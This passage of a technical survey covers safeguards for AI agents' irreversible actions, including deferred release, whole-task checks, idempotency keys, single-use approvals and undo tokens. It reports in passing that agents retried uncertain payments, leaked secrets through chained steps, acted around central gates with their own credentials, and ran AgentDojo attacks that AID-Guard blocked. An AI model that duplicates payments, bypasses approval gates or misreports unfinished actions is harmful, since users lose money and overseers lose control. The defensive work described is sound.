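2. The agent makes the three bookings. Atomix runs them at once, and the agent gets the providers' real confirmations.
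3. The agent calls the email tool. Atomix holds the call and replies that the email is in a queue.
4. When every call has returned, the software that runs the agent seals the task, which closes its list of reads and effects. A late addition makes Atomix abort.
5. Atomix checks that no earlier work on the same bookings is still pending, and that nothing the agent read has changed since.
6. If both checks pass, Atomix sends the email and treats the bookings as final. If the task fails, Atomix cancels the bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

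If no car is available, the user still loses the hotel's $40 cancellation fee, but the client doesn't get a false confirmation. Holding the bookings as well would avoid the fee, but then the agent couldn't find out whether the hotel had a room. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) suggests that providers offer price quotes, or provisional reservations that expire by themselves. The agent could then learn what it needs without committing.

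### Waiting for other agents

The fifth step matters when agents share records. Suppose that another agent is moving the hotel booking to a different date just as the email is ready to go. Atomix numbers tasks in order and keeps a marker, the frontier, for each record. The frontier reaches a number only when every lower-numbered task that touches the record has finished. If e(T) is the number of task T, the task may finish only when

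```
frontier(r) >= e(T)   for every record r that T read or changed
```

If the date change is task 41 and the trip is task 42, the email waits for task 41. Atomix then detects that the hotel booking has changed since the agent read it, so it aborts task 42 and retries it with the new date. Tasks that use other records don't have to wait.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four agents working on the same orders, where one agent might cancel an order while another changed its delivery address. Locking the order only during each call allowed an average of 4.9 conflicting updates per run, while Atomix allowed none in 100 runs. But Atomix depends on the surrounding software to move the frontier correctly. When the team moved it too early, all 200 trials finished out of order, and when they never moved it, nothing was released.

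Atomix can also be too cautious, because it starts again whenever a record's version changes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot whose version number changes after an audit update, although the snapshot is still safe to use. If another agent added a harmless note to the hotel booking, Atomix might cancel the whole trip and rebook it, at a cost of $40.

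### Recovery from injected faults

Mohammadi and colleagues ran agents on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and on tasks involving websites and desktop programs. They introduced random faults, such as tool crashes or lost replies. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed without leaving duplicates or unwanted changes.

| Method | Shop, 10% of calls faulty | Shop, 30% faulty | Websites, 30% faulty | Desktop, 30% faulty |
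|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 57% | 37% |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 53% | 53% | 37% |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 33% | 3% | 48% | 32% |
| Try, then confirm or cancel | 40% | 3% | 18% | 6% |
| Saga | 37% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| No recovery method | 27% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Checkpoint replay restores the agent's saved state and runs the work again. On the shop tasks with 30% of calls faulty, it succeeded in 16 of 30 cases and Atomix in 17, a statistical tie. A larger comparison at a 10% fault rate, with 114 runs each, was also a statistical tie, with 61 successes for checkpoint replay and 67 for Atomix.

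Every other method scored between 0% and 7% on the shop tasks at the higher fault rate, but locks with a log and rollback did much better on websites and desktops. The website test used only ten different tasks, and the desktop test only seven. The team wrote its own versions of all the alternatives, so the results compare general methods rather than finished products.

Mohammadi and colleagues chose the extreme 30% fault rate as a stress test, not as an estimate of real conditions. At that rate, a task with ten calls would have less than a 3% chance of avoiding a fault. Even without faults, the agent completed only six of ten shop tasks with Atomix, so the 57% probably reflects the limits of the model, GPT-4.1, at least as much as the faults.

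### Emails that should never go out

Another test measured delay more directly. The agent tried to send an email in a task that then had to be cancelled for one of five reasons, with 100 trials for each reason. A leak means the email went out despite the cancellation.

| Reason for cancelling | Saga | Checkpoint replay | Atomix | Atomix with email in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool failed | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
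| The agent had tried several plans and chose another | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The agent's information was out of date | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A final check rejected the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The task timed out | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total leaks in 500 trials | 400 | 200 | 0 | 300 |

Sagas leaked because they sent the email and then couldn't undo it. Checkpoint replay leaked when it retried a call, much like the restored agents that repeated payments. In a companion test, every method delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything.

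The 80% and 40% leak rates depend on the equal mix of cancellation reasons. If every cancellation came from out-of-date information, checkpoint replay would leak nothing and Atomix with the wrong label would leak every time. The reliable finding is therefore which failures each method can handle, rather than how often it leaked.

Two older methods also leaked nothing once the team had fully set them up for email. One requests a provisional action from each tool, then confirms or cancels it, and needed about 50 lines of code per tool. The other combines locks, a log and rollback with an explicit rule for holding each kind of effect, and needed about 30 lines per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The test therefore supports holding irreversible actions in general, and Atomix's main advantage over these two methods is that it takes less work to set up.

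Some developers may prefer something simpler still. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that Atomix assumes developers will adopt its whole way of running tasks and describing resources. The paper proposes a minimal gate that only has to stop calls, with no compensation or rollback.

### Checking the whole task before release

Atomix doesn't check whether an email or payment makes sense. In a test with 22 invalid actions, it released all 22 when used alone and none when combined with a separate content check. It also has no fixed waiting period, so it releases a mistaken payment in an otherwise successful task as soon as the task is ready, which may leave no time for anyone to notice the mistake.

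Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, make a check of the whole task part of the release process. Cordon, which the team published in June, applies file changes to a private copy of the workspace and puts outgoing actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results went into each later step. Its rule for releasing a task T at time t is

```
C(t) = (user's intent, agent's authority, policy) at time t
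commit(T) requires valid(T, C(t)), staged(E) and recoverable(W, D)
```

E is the set of outgoing actions, which must all still be in the outbox. W and D are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to undo. Cordon uses the policy in force at release, so if a company blocks a supplier while a payment to that supplier is in the outbox, the payment should fail the check.

The record of earlier results helps when each step looks harmless on its own. In the team's example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains an API key, summarises the log and drafts a Slack message from the summary. Reading logs and messaging colleagues are both normal, but together they could expose the key. Cordon can trace the message back to the log even if the summary doesn't reproduce the key exactly.

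Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows with the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage. Cordon intercepted all 45 before any damage. A high score was likely because the team designed the workflows around risks that spread over several steps, which Cordon is designed to detect. The team also built the versions of the existing defences used in the test.

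All 45 workflows were risky, so they can't be used to measure how often Cordon blocks legitimate work. It is somewhat reassuring that Cordon did not lower the agent's success rate on two sets of ordinary tasks. The rate was 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on the first set, and 100% in both cases on the second.

How long a task takes with Cordon depends on whether the held actions are approved or rejected. The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon, 31.4 seconds when the test approved every held action and 23.6 seconds when it rejected them all. Rejection saved time because the agent stopped earlier. Six extra seconds is hardly enough for a person to read and judge a request, so real approvals would probably take much longer.

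### When the agent needs a real result

The email in the trip example comes last, so nothing depends on its result. But if the agent has to pay a deposit mid-task to get a booking code for the next step, it can't take that step while the payment is queued. Mohammadi and colleagues' combined test of faults and shared orders also put the irreversible step last, so it provides little evidence about delaying actions that later steps depend on.

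The developer can split such a task in two and release the deposit at the end of the first part, before anyone knows whether the second part will work. Sometimes delaying an action defeats its purpose. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that negotiates for a user, which can't learn the other side's reaction without sending an offer.

The agent might also mistake the placeholder for success and tell the user that the email has been sent. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a clearer reply for slow laboratory tools, in which the software tells the model explicitly that the work is still running and the result will arrive later. *MemTX* (2026) avoids placeholders by refusing the call. If an agent tries to issue a refund before establishing whether the customer is eligible, the software gives the reason for the refusal,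 and the agent can try again once it has resolved the question. Refusal is safer for an agent that misreads placeholders, but the agent has to remember to retry the call.

### Two irreversible actions at once

Suppose the agent has to pay a $500 deposit and email the client that it has paid. Atomix holds both actions until the task is ready, but must then release them one at a time. If the payment goes through and the email server fails permanently, the client never hears about the payment. If the email goes out first, the client might read about a payment that never happened.

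Atomix retries a failed release, then stops and records what went out and what didn't. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that Atomix can't do better, and Trofimov and Novikov list this as a limit of any software that works above the tools. Removing that limit would require the services involved, such as a bank and a mail server, to join one distributed transaction, which ordinary services don't support.

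The risk of leaving a task partly done grows with the number of irreversible actions. If each release has a 1% chance of permanent failure, a task with two such actions ends up partly done about 1% of the time, and a task with ten about 9%. Atomix releases actions in the order the agent requested them. To limit the harm, the agent should request the payment before the email, because somebody can send a missing email later.

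### Who decides what is irreversible

Delay protects only actions that are labelled correctly, as the 300 leaks show. In a separate set of 200 trials, 17 irreversible actions leaked because they had the wrong class, and adapters that listed too few records caused 66 conflicting updates. Listing too many records added waiting time but caused no errors.

Experts disagree about which actions are irreversible. Atomix treats an email as irreversible, but *Task-State Governance* (2026) says that a follow-up cancellation message can compensate for a mistaken notification. That seems reasonable if the message gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it leaked a password. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) divides actions into twelve classes. It rates a trade that the bank can still cancel as partially reversible and a transfer of funds as irreversible.

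Waghmare and Sufi use five levels, each with a suggested rule for the agent:

| Level | What it means | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Another action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
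| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse or make up for the effect | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Their draft ratings put 115 of 536 tools in R4. But a tool's name often isn't enough to determine its level. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsent text. Text in a plain form came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Similarly, a refundable flight booking can be reversed at some cost, but a non-refundable one may not be reversible. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, then can cancel only the hotel. An Atomix adapter can choose the class from the details of each call, but the developer has to foresee which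 details affect reversibility.

The tools' own labels provide little help. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no safety labels. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 12.9% of 98,291 tools had a usable label for whether they were destructive. Even where labels exist, they have no equivalent of R2. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels on 481 tools to their own levels, the results differed from the draft ratings for 118 tools, and 20 tools that needed approval under the ratings would have run without it under the converted labels.

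Automatic searches also miss many destructive tools. In a sample of 40 code repositories, *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports that manual review found 319 destructive tools, of which its automatic method had flagged only 54. In a separate check of 60 tools, every disagreement about whether a tool was destructive concerned actions the reviewers considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

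The safest default is to hold any call to an unknown tool. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does this by assigning unknown calls to R4, whereas RAC assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects. If a call is held unnecessarily, the result is a delay or an extra request for approval, which is easier to put right than an email sent to the wrong person.

### When the token expires during the wait

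Suppose the agent gets a five-minute token for the confirmation email at noon and calls the email tool at 12:02, but the search for a car lasts until 12:10. If the gateway checked the token only at 12:02, the expiry no longer limits when the email can be sent. Zhu and Wang describe the same gap for revoked tokens. If the gateway checks at 12:10, it refuses a legitimate email. Single-action tokens such as SPT-Txn's and OASNT's are even more likely to expire before the action is carried out, because they are shorter-lived.

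It is better to check the token again when the action is released and renew it if necessary. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares the permission's start and expiry times with a trusted clock just before the action takes effect. Renewal doesn't require restarting the task. *Nexus* (2026) tested six commands that were queued when the server replaced the device's credential. None ran while the device still had the old credential, but all six original commands completed after the device got a new one.

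The new token must count against the same approval, as Xu and colleagues require, or the agent could send one email from the queue and another with the new token. The new token also needs a record of what the user approved. Surapani and colleagues warn that expiry partway through a task can force a new authorisation without reconstructing its purpose, and that asking for approval too often wears people out. An issuer could avoid most of these requests by renewing the token automatically while the user's approval still stands and the action hasn't changed.

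An approval can be withdrawn before its token expires, so an unexpired token doesn't prove that the approval still stands. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that the provider check authority in the same database operation that carries out the action. If a separate service handles approvals, that service issues an expiring, single-use reservation, which the provider uses up as it makes the change. Santos-Grueiro tested this with agents that fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the fixes, after the owner had silently withdrawn permission to publish to the live system. A server that checked only the software's version accepted all 12 unauthorised releases, while the protected server accepted none. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate permission.

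Santos-Grueiro also connected the method to Atomix, which then refused actions whose authority had lapsed since an earlier successful check. A person's approval during the wait shouldn't bypass this check either. In *Faramesh* (2026), when the user approves a held action, the software evaluates it again under its current rules instead of releasing it directly.

An outside bank or mail server is unlikely to consult a company's approval service in the middle of its own database operation. If it doesn't, the latest the gateway can check is just before sending, which leaves a short gap. Salas (2026) accepts this gap in *Authority at Commit Time*, where a central service checks the agent's proposal against the current rules and puts approved actions in an outbox. A later rule change doesn't withdraw them automatically, so cancelling one takes a new decision. This is reasonable if the outbox empties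 within seconds, but an action that waits for hours should go through the check again.

These safeguards work only if the agent has no other way to reach the provider. In Salas's local tests, 18 approved commands produced 18 effects when every action went through the central service. When workers also had their own credentials, they produced eight more effects outside the service. A comparison with the provider's records detected all eight, but only after they had happened.

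## When nobody knows whether an action took effect

However carefully the gateway checks an action before releasing it, the provider's reply may never arrive. Suppose the gateway sends the $500 payment and the connection drops. The agent can retry, compensate by asking for the money back, or do nothing. Engineers disagree about which is safest, because the right choice depends on what happened at the bank:

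| | The bank has paid | The bank never got the request |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The supplier gets $1,000 | The supplier gets $500, as intended |
| Compensate | The money comes back and the bill is unpaid | The agent asks for money that never moved |
| Do nothing | The supplier has $500, as intended | The bill is unpaid |

Compensating leaves the bill unpaid whether or not the payment went through, and it may not be possible. A refund request normally needs the payment's reference number, which was in the lost reply. If there was no payment, a payment company will probably refuse the refund. Adyen, for example, caps refunds at the amount collected by default, according to its developer guide *API idempotency* (2026). But a supplier that trusts the request might refund $500 it never received.

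The request may also still be on its way. If it is, a retry results in two payments. A refund request fails because there is nothing to refund yet, and the payment then goes through.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for when a retry is justified:

```
retry only if  the provider will treat it as a repeat of the original
           or  every possibility that fits the evidence is one in which
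               the original has ended without any effect
```

A lookup that finds no payment doesn't satisfy the second condition, because the request might be delayed or the lookup might be out of date. Models often retry anyway. In simulated software tasks with no idempotency key available, GPT-5.6 Terra retried in 93% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 76%. The models ran with reasoning turned off and weren't told that a lookup could be out of date. Still, both retried less often when "retry" was the first option listed, which is a good reason to enforce the rule in software.

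### Checking before retrying

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes a wrapper around each tool that checks whether an action took effect before retrying it. For a payment, the wrapper reports success if it finds the payment, resends the request if it finds that the payment is absent, and waits and checks again if the evidence is inconclusive. In the published procedure, a wrapper that runs out of attempts reports failure even if every check was inconclusive. An agent that acted on this report might request a new payment, so the wrapper should report "unknown" as a separate result.

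Mansoor and colleagues accept that checking leaves a small risk of duplicates if the provider doesn't support keys. Li proves that no amount of checking can remove it. Suppose an agent looks for the payment for ten minutes, then pays again if it finds nothing. During those ten minutes, a request that never reached the bank looks exactly the same as one stuck in a queue for an hour, so the agent pays again either way. A rule that always completes a missing payment within time T will therefore cause a duplicate whenever

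```
delay of the original > T + time for a payment to show up in a lookup
```

Waiting works if the provider guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of cases. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of cases, and the average task took 50 minutes. Having the surrounding software attach idempotency keys succeeded in 94% of cases and took a minute and a half.

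An unreliable lookup can lead to more duplicate actions than no lookup at all. Frontier models duplicated about 30% of the unprotected actions they could look up, compared with 13% of the actions they couldn't check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew whether the action had taken effect.

### What the provider does with a key

With an idempotency key, the provider decides whether a request is a repeat, and it is the only party that knows what it has already done. In Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, the payment company describes three cases:

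| What went wrong the first time | What the server does with the retry |
|---|---|
| The request never arrived | It sees a new key and processes the payment |
| The server failed partway | It continues the work, or starts again if its database undid the first attempt |
| The reply got lost | It returns the saved reply |

The provider also has to check that the retry matches the original request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe compares the retry's parameters with those of the original and returns an error if they differ. If an agent's model rewrites the request and changes $500 to $550, the retry fails and no second payment is made. The gateway should therefore store the original request and resend it.

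Misleading labels are another reason to let software choose the key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and mentioned an unrelated one. When the unrelated key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", the model reused the valid key in 10 of 40 runs, retried with the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the label was "Alternative key string", it used the valid key in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes. The key must also stay the same if another agent takes over. Mansoor and colleagues compute it partly from the agent's identity and the time, so a second agent that recomputed it would get a different key.

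An action may have taken effect even if the request returned an error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat a 500 error, its code for an internal fault, as an unknown outcome. In Stripe's older API, retrying with the same idempotency key returns the saved error, even if Stripe has since completed the payment. The developer has to look up the payment or wait for a notification, and shouldn't use a new key until the outcome is clear. If the original request includes the developer's own invoice number, the developer can find the payment without Stripe's reference. For up to 30 days, PayPal responds to a repeated refund request with the current state of the original transaction, which is more informative than a saved error.

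### When the provider forgets the key

Providers keep idempotency keys for limited periods, which vary widely. The table compares the limits for Adyen, Stripe's older API, Stripe's newer API (from *API v2 overview*), Nuvei (from *Idempotency support*) and Lead Bank (from its developer documentation).

| Provider | How long it recognises a key | What happens to a later repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe, newer API | 30 days | It no longer counts as a repeat |
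| Adyen | At least 7 days | The guarantee has lapsed |
| Lead Bank | 48 hours | The key is free for another request |
| Stripe, older API | At least 24 hours | It may run as a new request |
| Nuvei | 15 minutes | It runs as a new request |

Suppose an agent sends a payment at 5 pm on Friday, crashes, and restarts at 9 am on Monday, 64 hours later. CapLease, the ledger that counts how often each approval has been used, would compute the same key as before, but three of these five services might have deleted it by then and could pay again. The ledger should also record when it first sent the request, and stop automatic retries before the provider's time limit. Stripe advises developers using its older API not to retry after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one. If they still can't establish what happened, they should contact Stripe support before repeating the payment.

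A key also works only within a certain scope. Adyen recognises it across one company's account but not across regions, so a gateway that switches to another region during an outage could pay twice. If its store of keys is unavailable, Adyen suggests either pausing or sending requests without a key. Sending without one may be reasonable for new payments, but it would be a mistake for a payment whose outcome is unknown.

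*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) is an active IETF working group draft of a common standard. Version 08 is dated 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027. Under the draft, a provider should return error 422 if a client reuses a key with different details, and 409 if the original request is still running. A provider that lets keys expire must publish its policy, but the draft sets no minimum period, so Nuvei's 15 minutes would comply. Jena and colleagues also warn that a client can't assume a provider will honour a key unless it knows so beforehand, so an agent can't rely on a key it attaches to a call to an unfamiliar tool.

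### How AID-Guard handles an unknown outcome

Idempotency keys make it safe to repeat the same request, but sometimes the agent needs a replacement with a new key, for example because the old key has expired or an operator has cancelled the original. The provider treats requests with different keys as separate payments, so both could go through. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, prevent this by making the original and its replacement share one approval. For the $500 payment, their system works like this:

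1. The user reviews and signs the exact payment. AID-Guard ties the approval to one transaction, using details from its own records instead of the agent's account of them.
2. It reserves the approval's single use and issues a holder-bound token.
3. When the agent presents the token, AID-Guard marks it as claimed in its database. Only one claim can succeed.
4. Just before sending, AID-Guard reloads the approved request and checks that nothing relevant has changed at the provider. The agent can't substitute another account at this point.
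5. If a confirmation arrives, AID-Guard closes the approval. If none arrives, it keeps the approval reserved and issues no new token.
6. AID-Guard asks the provider for the final result. If the payment went through, it records that.
7. If the payment didn't go through, AID-Guard needs proof of this and a block at the provider that will reject the original if it turns up late. It can then release the approval or permit exactly one replacement.

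The block in step 7 makes the replacement safe. Without it, the provider could correctly report no payment at noon, AID-Guard could send a replacement at 12:01, and the delayed original could arrive at 12:02. With Stripe, cancelling the original payment is the block, because Stripe then refuses any later attempt to confirm it.

Zhu and Wang's ledger similarly quarantines part of a budget when an outcome is unknown. AID-Guard adds a final check of the request and sets conditions for a replacement.

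### A stolen signing key and a late revocation

AID-Guard writes a database record when it issues a single-use token and reserves the approval, and a claim fails if the token has no matching record. The signing key alone therefore can't produce a working token, whereas an ordinary issuer's key would be enough.

Other thefts would still be serious. A thief who took over the gateway or the database, or stole the key used for users' approvals, could authorise payments. Someone who forged the provider's evidence that a payment had not taken effect could obtain a replacement for a payment that had gone through.

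Before contacting a provider such as Stripe, AID-Guard saves the request in an outbox. An operator's revocation stops the payment only if it reaches the database before this entry. After that, the request may already be at the provider, and changing the company's own records can't recall it. A late revocation can still prevent a replacement, and AID-Guard attaches the eventual result to the original approval, but the operator can't assume the payment has been stopped until that result arrives. A late revocation could reliably stop the payment only if the provider checked authority as it made the payment, as Santos-Grueiro proposes.

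### What happened with Stripe and Resend

Tong and colleagues ran 210 trials in Stripe's test mode, in seven groups of 30. The groups covered valid payments, repeats, conflicting uses of a key, duplicate deliveries, replacements, lookups and unauthenticated access attempts. Every trial matched the team's prediction. Stripe's records showed one payment object in each trial that should have created one, and none in the unauthenticated trials.

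Separate tests concentrated on recovery, some of them with Resend, a service that sends emails:

| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the original, then send one replacement | 30 with Stripe, 10 with Resend | One effect each time |
| Confirm and cancel a payment at the same moment | 30 with Stripe | The cancellation won every time, with no charge |
| Crash after Stripe cancels, before the local record | 10 with Stripe | No replacement until a lookup confirmed the cancellation |

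None of these 80 runs produced a duplicate, but the true rate could still be almost 4%. The cancellation came first in all 30 races, so they didn't test what happens when the payment comes first, though other tests covered payments that had already gone through. The recovery tests mainly exercised the providers' side of the process, while the 210 trials went through AID-Guard's own checks before reaching Stripe.

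In another experiment, Tong and colleagues used a simulated provider and removed AID-Guard's safeguards one at a time. Removing the final check let altered requests through. Removing the record of the block caused no duplicates, because the provider's own keys and cancellations still prevented them. The team rightly points out that this doesn't make the block unnecessary, but it suggests that much of the protection against duplicates comes from the provider.

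The team also tested what happens when an attacker completely controls the agent. They took 44 attacks from AgentDojo and submitted them directly, without a model that might refuse. All 44 succeeded without protection, but AID-Guard blocked every one and let through all 44 matching legitimate requests. The test supplied the correct list of approved actions, so it shows that AID-Guard enforces approvals but doesn't show whether users would approve the right actions.

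### What strict approval costs

AID-Guard's strictest setting requires every detail of a call to match the approval, and each approval works only once. On 48 ordinary tasks, this setting cut the completion rate by 43.8 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 35.4 points for Qwen3 Max. Most of the additional failures occurred when agents called permitted tools with details that differed slightly from the approval. For example, an agent can't send an email if its wording differs from the approved text.

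Tong and colleagues then reran the tasks with looser settings. Agents could fill in certain fields themselves or narrow an approved search, and in the loosest setting they could use each approval three times.

| Setting | Tasks completed, DeepSeek | Tasks completed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, first run | 41 of 48 | 42 of 48 |
| Strict, first run | 20 | 25 |
| Strict, second run | 12 | 17 |
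| Looser details, one use, second run | 14 | 18 |
| Looser details, three uses, second run | 22 | 26 |

None of the 864 attempted attacks succeeded across the three settings of the second run. Agents completed nine or ten more tasks under the loosest setting than under the strict one, but far fewer than unprotected agents had in the first run. The number of tasks completed under the same strict setting differed by eight between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

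Most of the gain came from allowing three uses, not from loosening the details. Three uses are fine for searching a calendar but not for the $500 payment, because the agent could then pay $1,500. An operator would have to choose the setting for each kind of action.

AID-Guard is also slow. A typical successful call took 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without it, and recovering from a lost reply took about 10 seconds. Tong and colleagues haven't optimised the prototype. A few seconds matter little for a supplier's invoice, but they would matter more for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

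### What providers must offer, and what is left for people

AID-Guard can permit a replacement only if the provider offers four things:

1. A lasting identifier for the original request, tied to its exact details.
2. A way to close that request for good, so that it can't take effect later.
3. A reliable lookup that distinguishes a completed payment from a closed request.
4. A record of the closure that lasts as long as recovery might take.

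Cancelling a retry on the company's own server doesn't meet the second requirement, because the server may already have sent the original request. The fourth requirement can also be limiting, because Tong and colleagues' block at Resend lasts only as long as Resend stores keys, which is 24 hours.

Li similarly asks tool designers to make every tool accept a key if its action is unsafe to repeat, and to provide a lookup for every action. Li also asks providers to publish how long requests and lookups can lag. The Model Context Protocol already lets a server label a tool as safe to repeat, but the label is only a hint, and the server doesn't have to recognise duplicates.

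If a provider lacks these features, AID-Guard keeps the approval reserved and sends neither a retry nor a replacement. Somebody then has to check the bank statement, call the bank or ask the supplier whether the money arrived. A statement that is a few hours behind can be misleading, so it is better to ask the bank whether it can still carry out the request.

If nobody can find out, a person has to decide which mistake would be worse. Let p be the chance that the original payment went through or still will, D the cost of a duplicate and L the cost of leaving the bill unpaid. Paying again makes sense when

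```
p × D < (1 - p) × L
```

Suppose that getting $500 back from a regular supplier takes $50 of staff time, and the late fee is $25. Paying again is worthwhile if p is below one third. If the payee is a stranger who would keep the money, D rises to $500, and paying again is worthwhile only if p is below about 5%.

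## Whether an undo needs authorisation of its own

Sometimes everyone knows what happened and wants it undone, but nobody has a valid token for the job. Take the trip again, with a hotel that keeps $40 of any cancelled booking:

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent books the hotel for $400 with a token that lasts 300 seconds |
| 300 | The token expires |
| 420 | The car company replies that it has no cars |
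| 421 | The agent tries to cancel the hotel, and the gateway returns a 401 error |

The cancellation is a tool call like any other, so it needs a valid token. A longer lifetime wouldn't help if the token contains a hash of the booking, because cancelling is a different action and the token wouldn't have allowed it even at second 10.

In this case the token has only expired, and nobody has a reason to distrust the agent. The issuer could sign a new token, provided that the user's approval to book the room also covers cancelling it. Suppose instead that an operator revoked the agent at second 200 because it had started booking rooms that nobody wanted. The issuer should refuse to sign anything more for that agent, but somebody still has to cancel the room, because the user has a hotel booking and no car.

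### Permission to act as permission to undo

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (June 2026), permission for an action includes permission to reverse it. A policy rule that allows an action under some condition "implicitly authorizes the compensation" if the condition later becomes false. This reasoning comes from sagas. The undo is part of the policy, so the instructions for a booking must include instructions for cancelling it. Irreversible actions need explicit permission.

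This lets a company decide about cancellations in advance, so no user has to answer a prompt at midnight. How well it works depends on the condition. If the rule allows a hotel booking "while the trip is going ahead", the missing car makes the condition false, so the rule permits the cancellation. If the rule allows any hotel under $500, the condition still holds at second 420, so the rule does not permit the cancellation.

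Expiry complicates this, because only unexpired permissions count towards an agent's authority in the Five-Plane architecture. The two rules fit together best if the governing software, rather than the agent, carries out the cancellation. The published software covers only the core of the policy engine, so it provides no evidence about real bookings.

### The undo as a new action

Zhang (2026) takes the stricter view in *Agent libOS*. Agent libOS, also from June, is software that controls agents' access to outside services. It has no compensation function, and Zhang writes that adding one would require a new protected operation with its own authority, data-flow checks and audit record.

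An undo needs its own authorisation partly because records never grant permission in this system. A log can show that the agent booked the hotel and that the hotel accepts cancellations, but neither fact entitles the agent to cancel. For every outside call, the agent must also be running, have permission for that resource, stay within the task's limits and budget, and either satisfy the policy or get a person's approval. Approval can't make up for a missing permission, so at second 420 the agent would need a new permission even if the user approved the cancellation. Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can't bring back a revoked permission.

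*Mnemosyne* (2026), which describes a system for repairing AI-generated workflows, applies the same principle. Recovery actions pass through the same gate as any other action, and the gate blocks any compensation that would leave something depending on a cancelled step. For example, it might block the cancellation of a hotel while an airport transfer to it was still booked. Zhu and colleagues likewise don't treat working backwards through the steps as sufficient authority to undo them.

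The objection is that a user may pay $400 for a room that the system could have cancelled for $40. Waghmare and Sufi judge reversibility partly by the recovery methods available to whoever is acting. By that standard, a booking that the agent can cancel after 299 seconds may need a person's help after 301, even though the hotel's terms haven't changed.

The two positions can be combined. When the agent books the room, the issuer can also grant a separate permission to undo the booking, with its own limits.

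### An undo token, a fresh approval or a standing policy

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues for deciding on the remedy when the issuer creates the original token. When an agent hands a task to another company's agent, the token may be all that crosses over, so a remedy that exists only in the first agent's plan gets left behind. But a remedy written into a five-minute token would expire with it. The undo therefore needs a token with its own deadline, held by a recovery service that is separate from the agent. Decoded, it might contain:

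```
{
  "sub": "user-381",
  "client_id": "recovery-service",
  "aud": "example-hotel-gateway",
  "action": "cancel_booking",
  "original": "idempotency key of the booking",
  "refund_to": "card that paid",
  "max_fee": "40.00",
  "max_uses": 1,
  "exp": 1796558400
}
```

This token lasts 24 hours. It identifies the booking by its idempotency key because the hotel's reference number doesn't exist until the booking succeeds. If the hotel can't find a booking by that key, the issuer has to add the reference number once the confirmation arrives.

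The alternatives are to ask the user after the failure or to have a standing policy. A policy might let the recovery service cancel any hotel booking from the past 24 hours if the fee is at most $50. None of these papers compares the three designs, so the following table is an analysis of how each would work.

| | Undo token | Fresh approval | Standing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking token has expired | Works until its own deadline | Works once the user replies | Works at once |
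| The operator has revoked the agent | Works if its authority comes from the user | Works if someone other than the agent cancels | Works if it names the recovery service, not the agent |
| A thief copies a credential | The thief can cancel one booking, or none if the token is holder-bound | There is no stored undo permission to copy | With the service's credential, the thief can cancel every booking the policy covers |
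| Main weakness | Somebody has to foresee the undo | The user may reply too late | It ignores what this user wants |

In the revocation row, the result depends on where the undo token's authority comes from. If the issuer derived it from the agent's authority, revoking the agent would also revoke the undo token. Zhu and Wang's protocol for long-running agents has a related rule that, after a revocation, the system must let work already under way finish, block it, or move it to authority that doesn't depend on the revoked source. The recovery service should ignore the revoked agent's requests to cancel, since an agent that books unwanted rooms might also cancel wanted ones. If a thief took over the user's account, the user's authority is suspect too, and the operator needs a separate way to cancel bookings.

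A break-in at the recovery service would be more serious than the theft of one token. If a company makes 1,000 hotel bookings a day and the service keeps each undo token for 24 hours, an intruder could cancel 1,000 bookings, costing $40,000 in fees. If the service instead deletes each token when its task ends, after an hour on average, it holds only about 42 tokens at a time, and the fees would be about $1,700.

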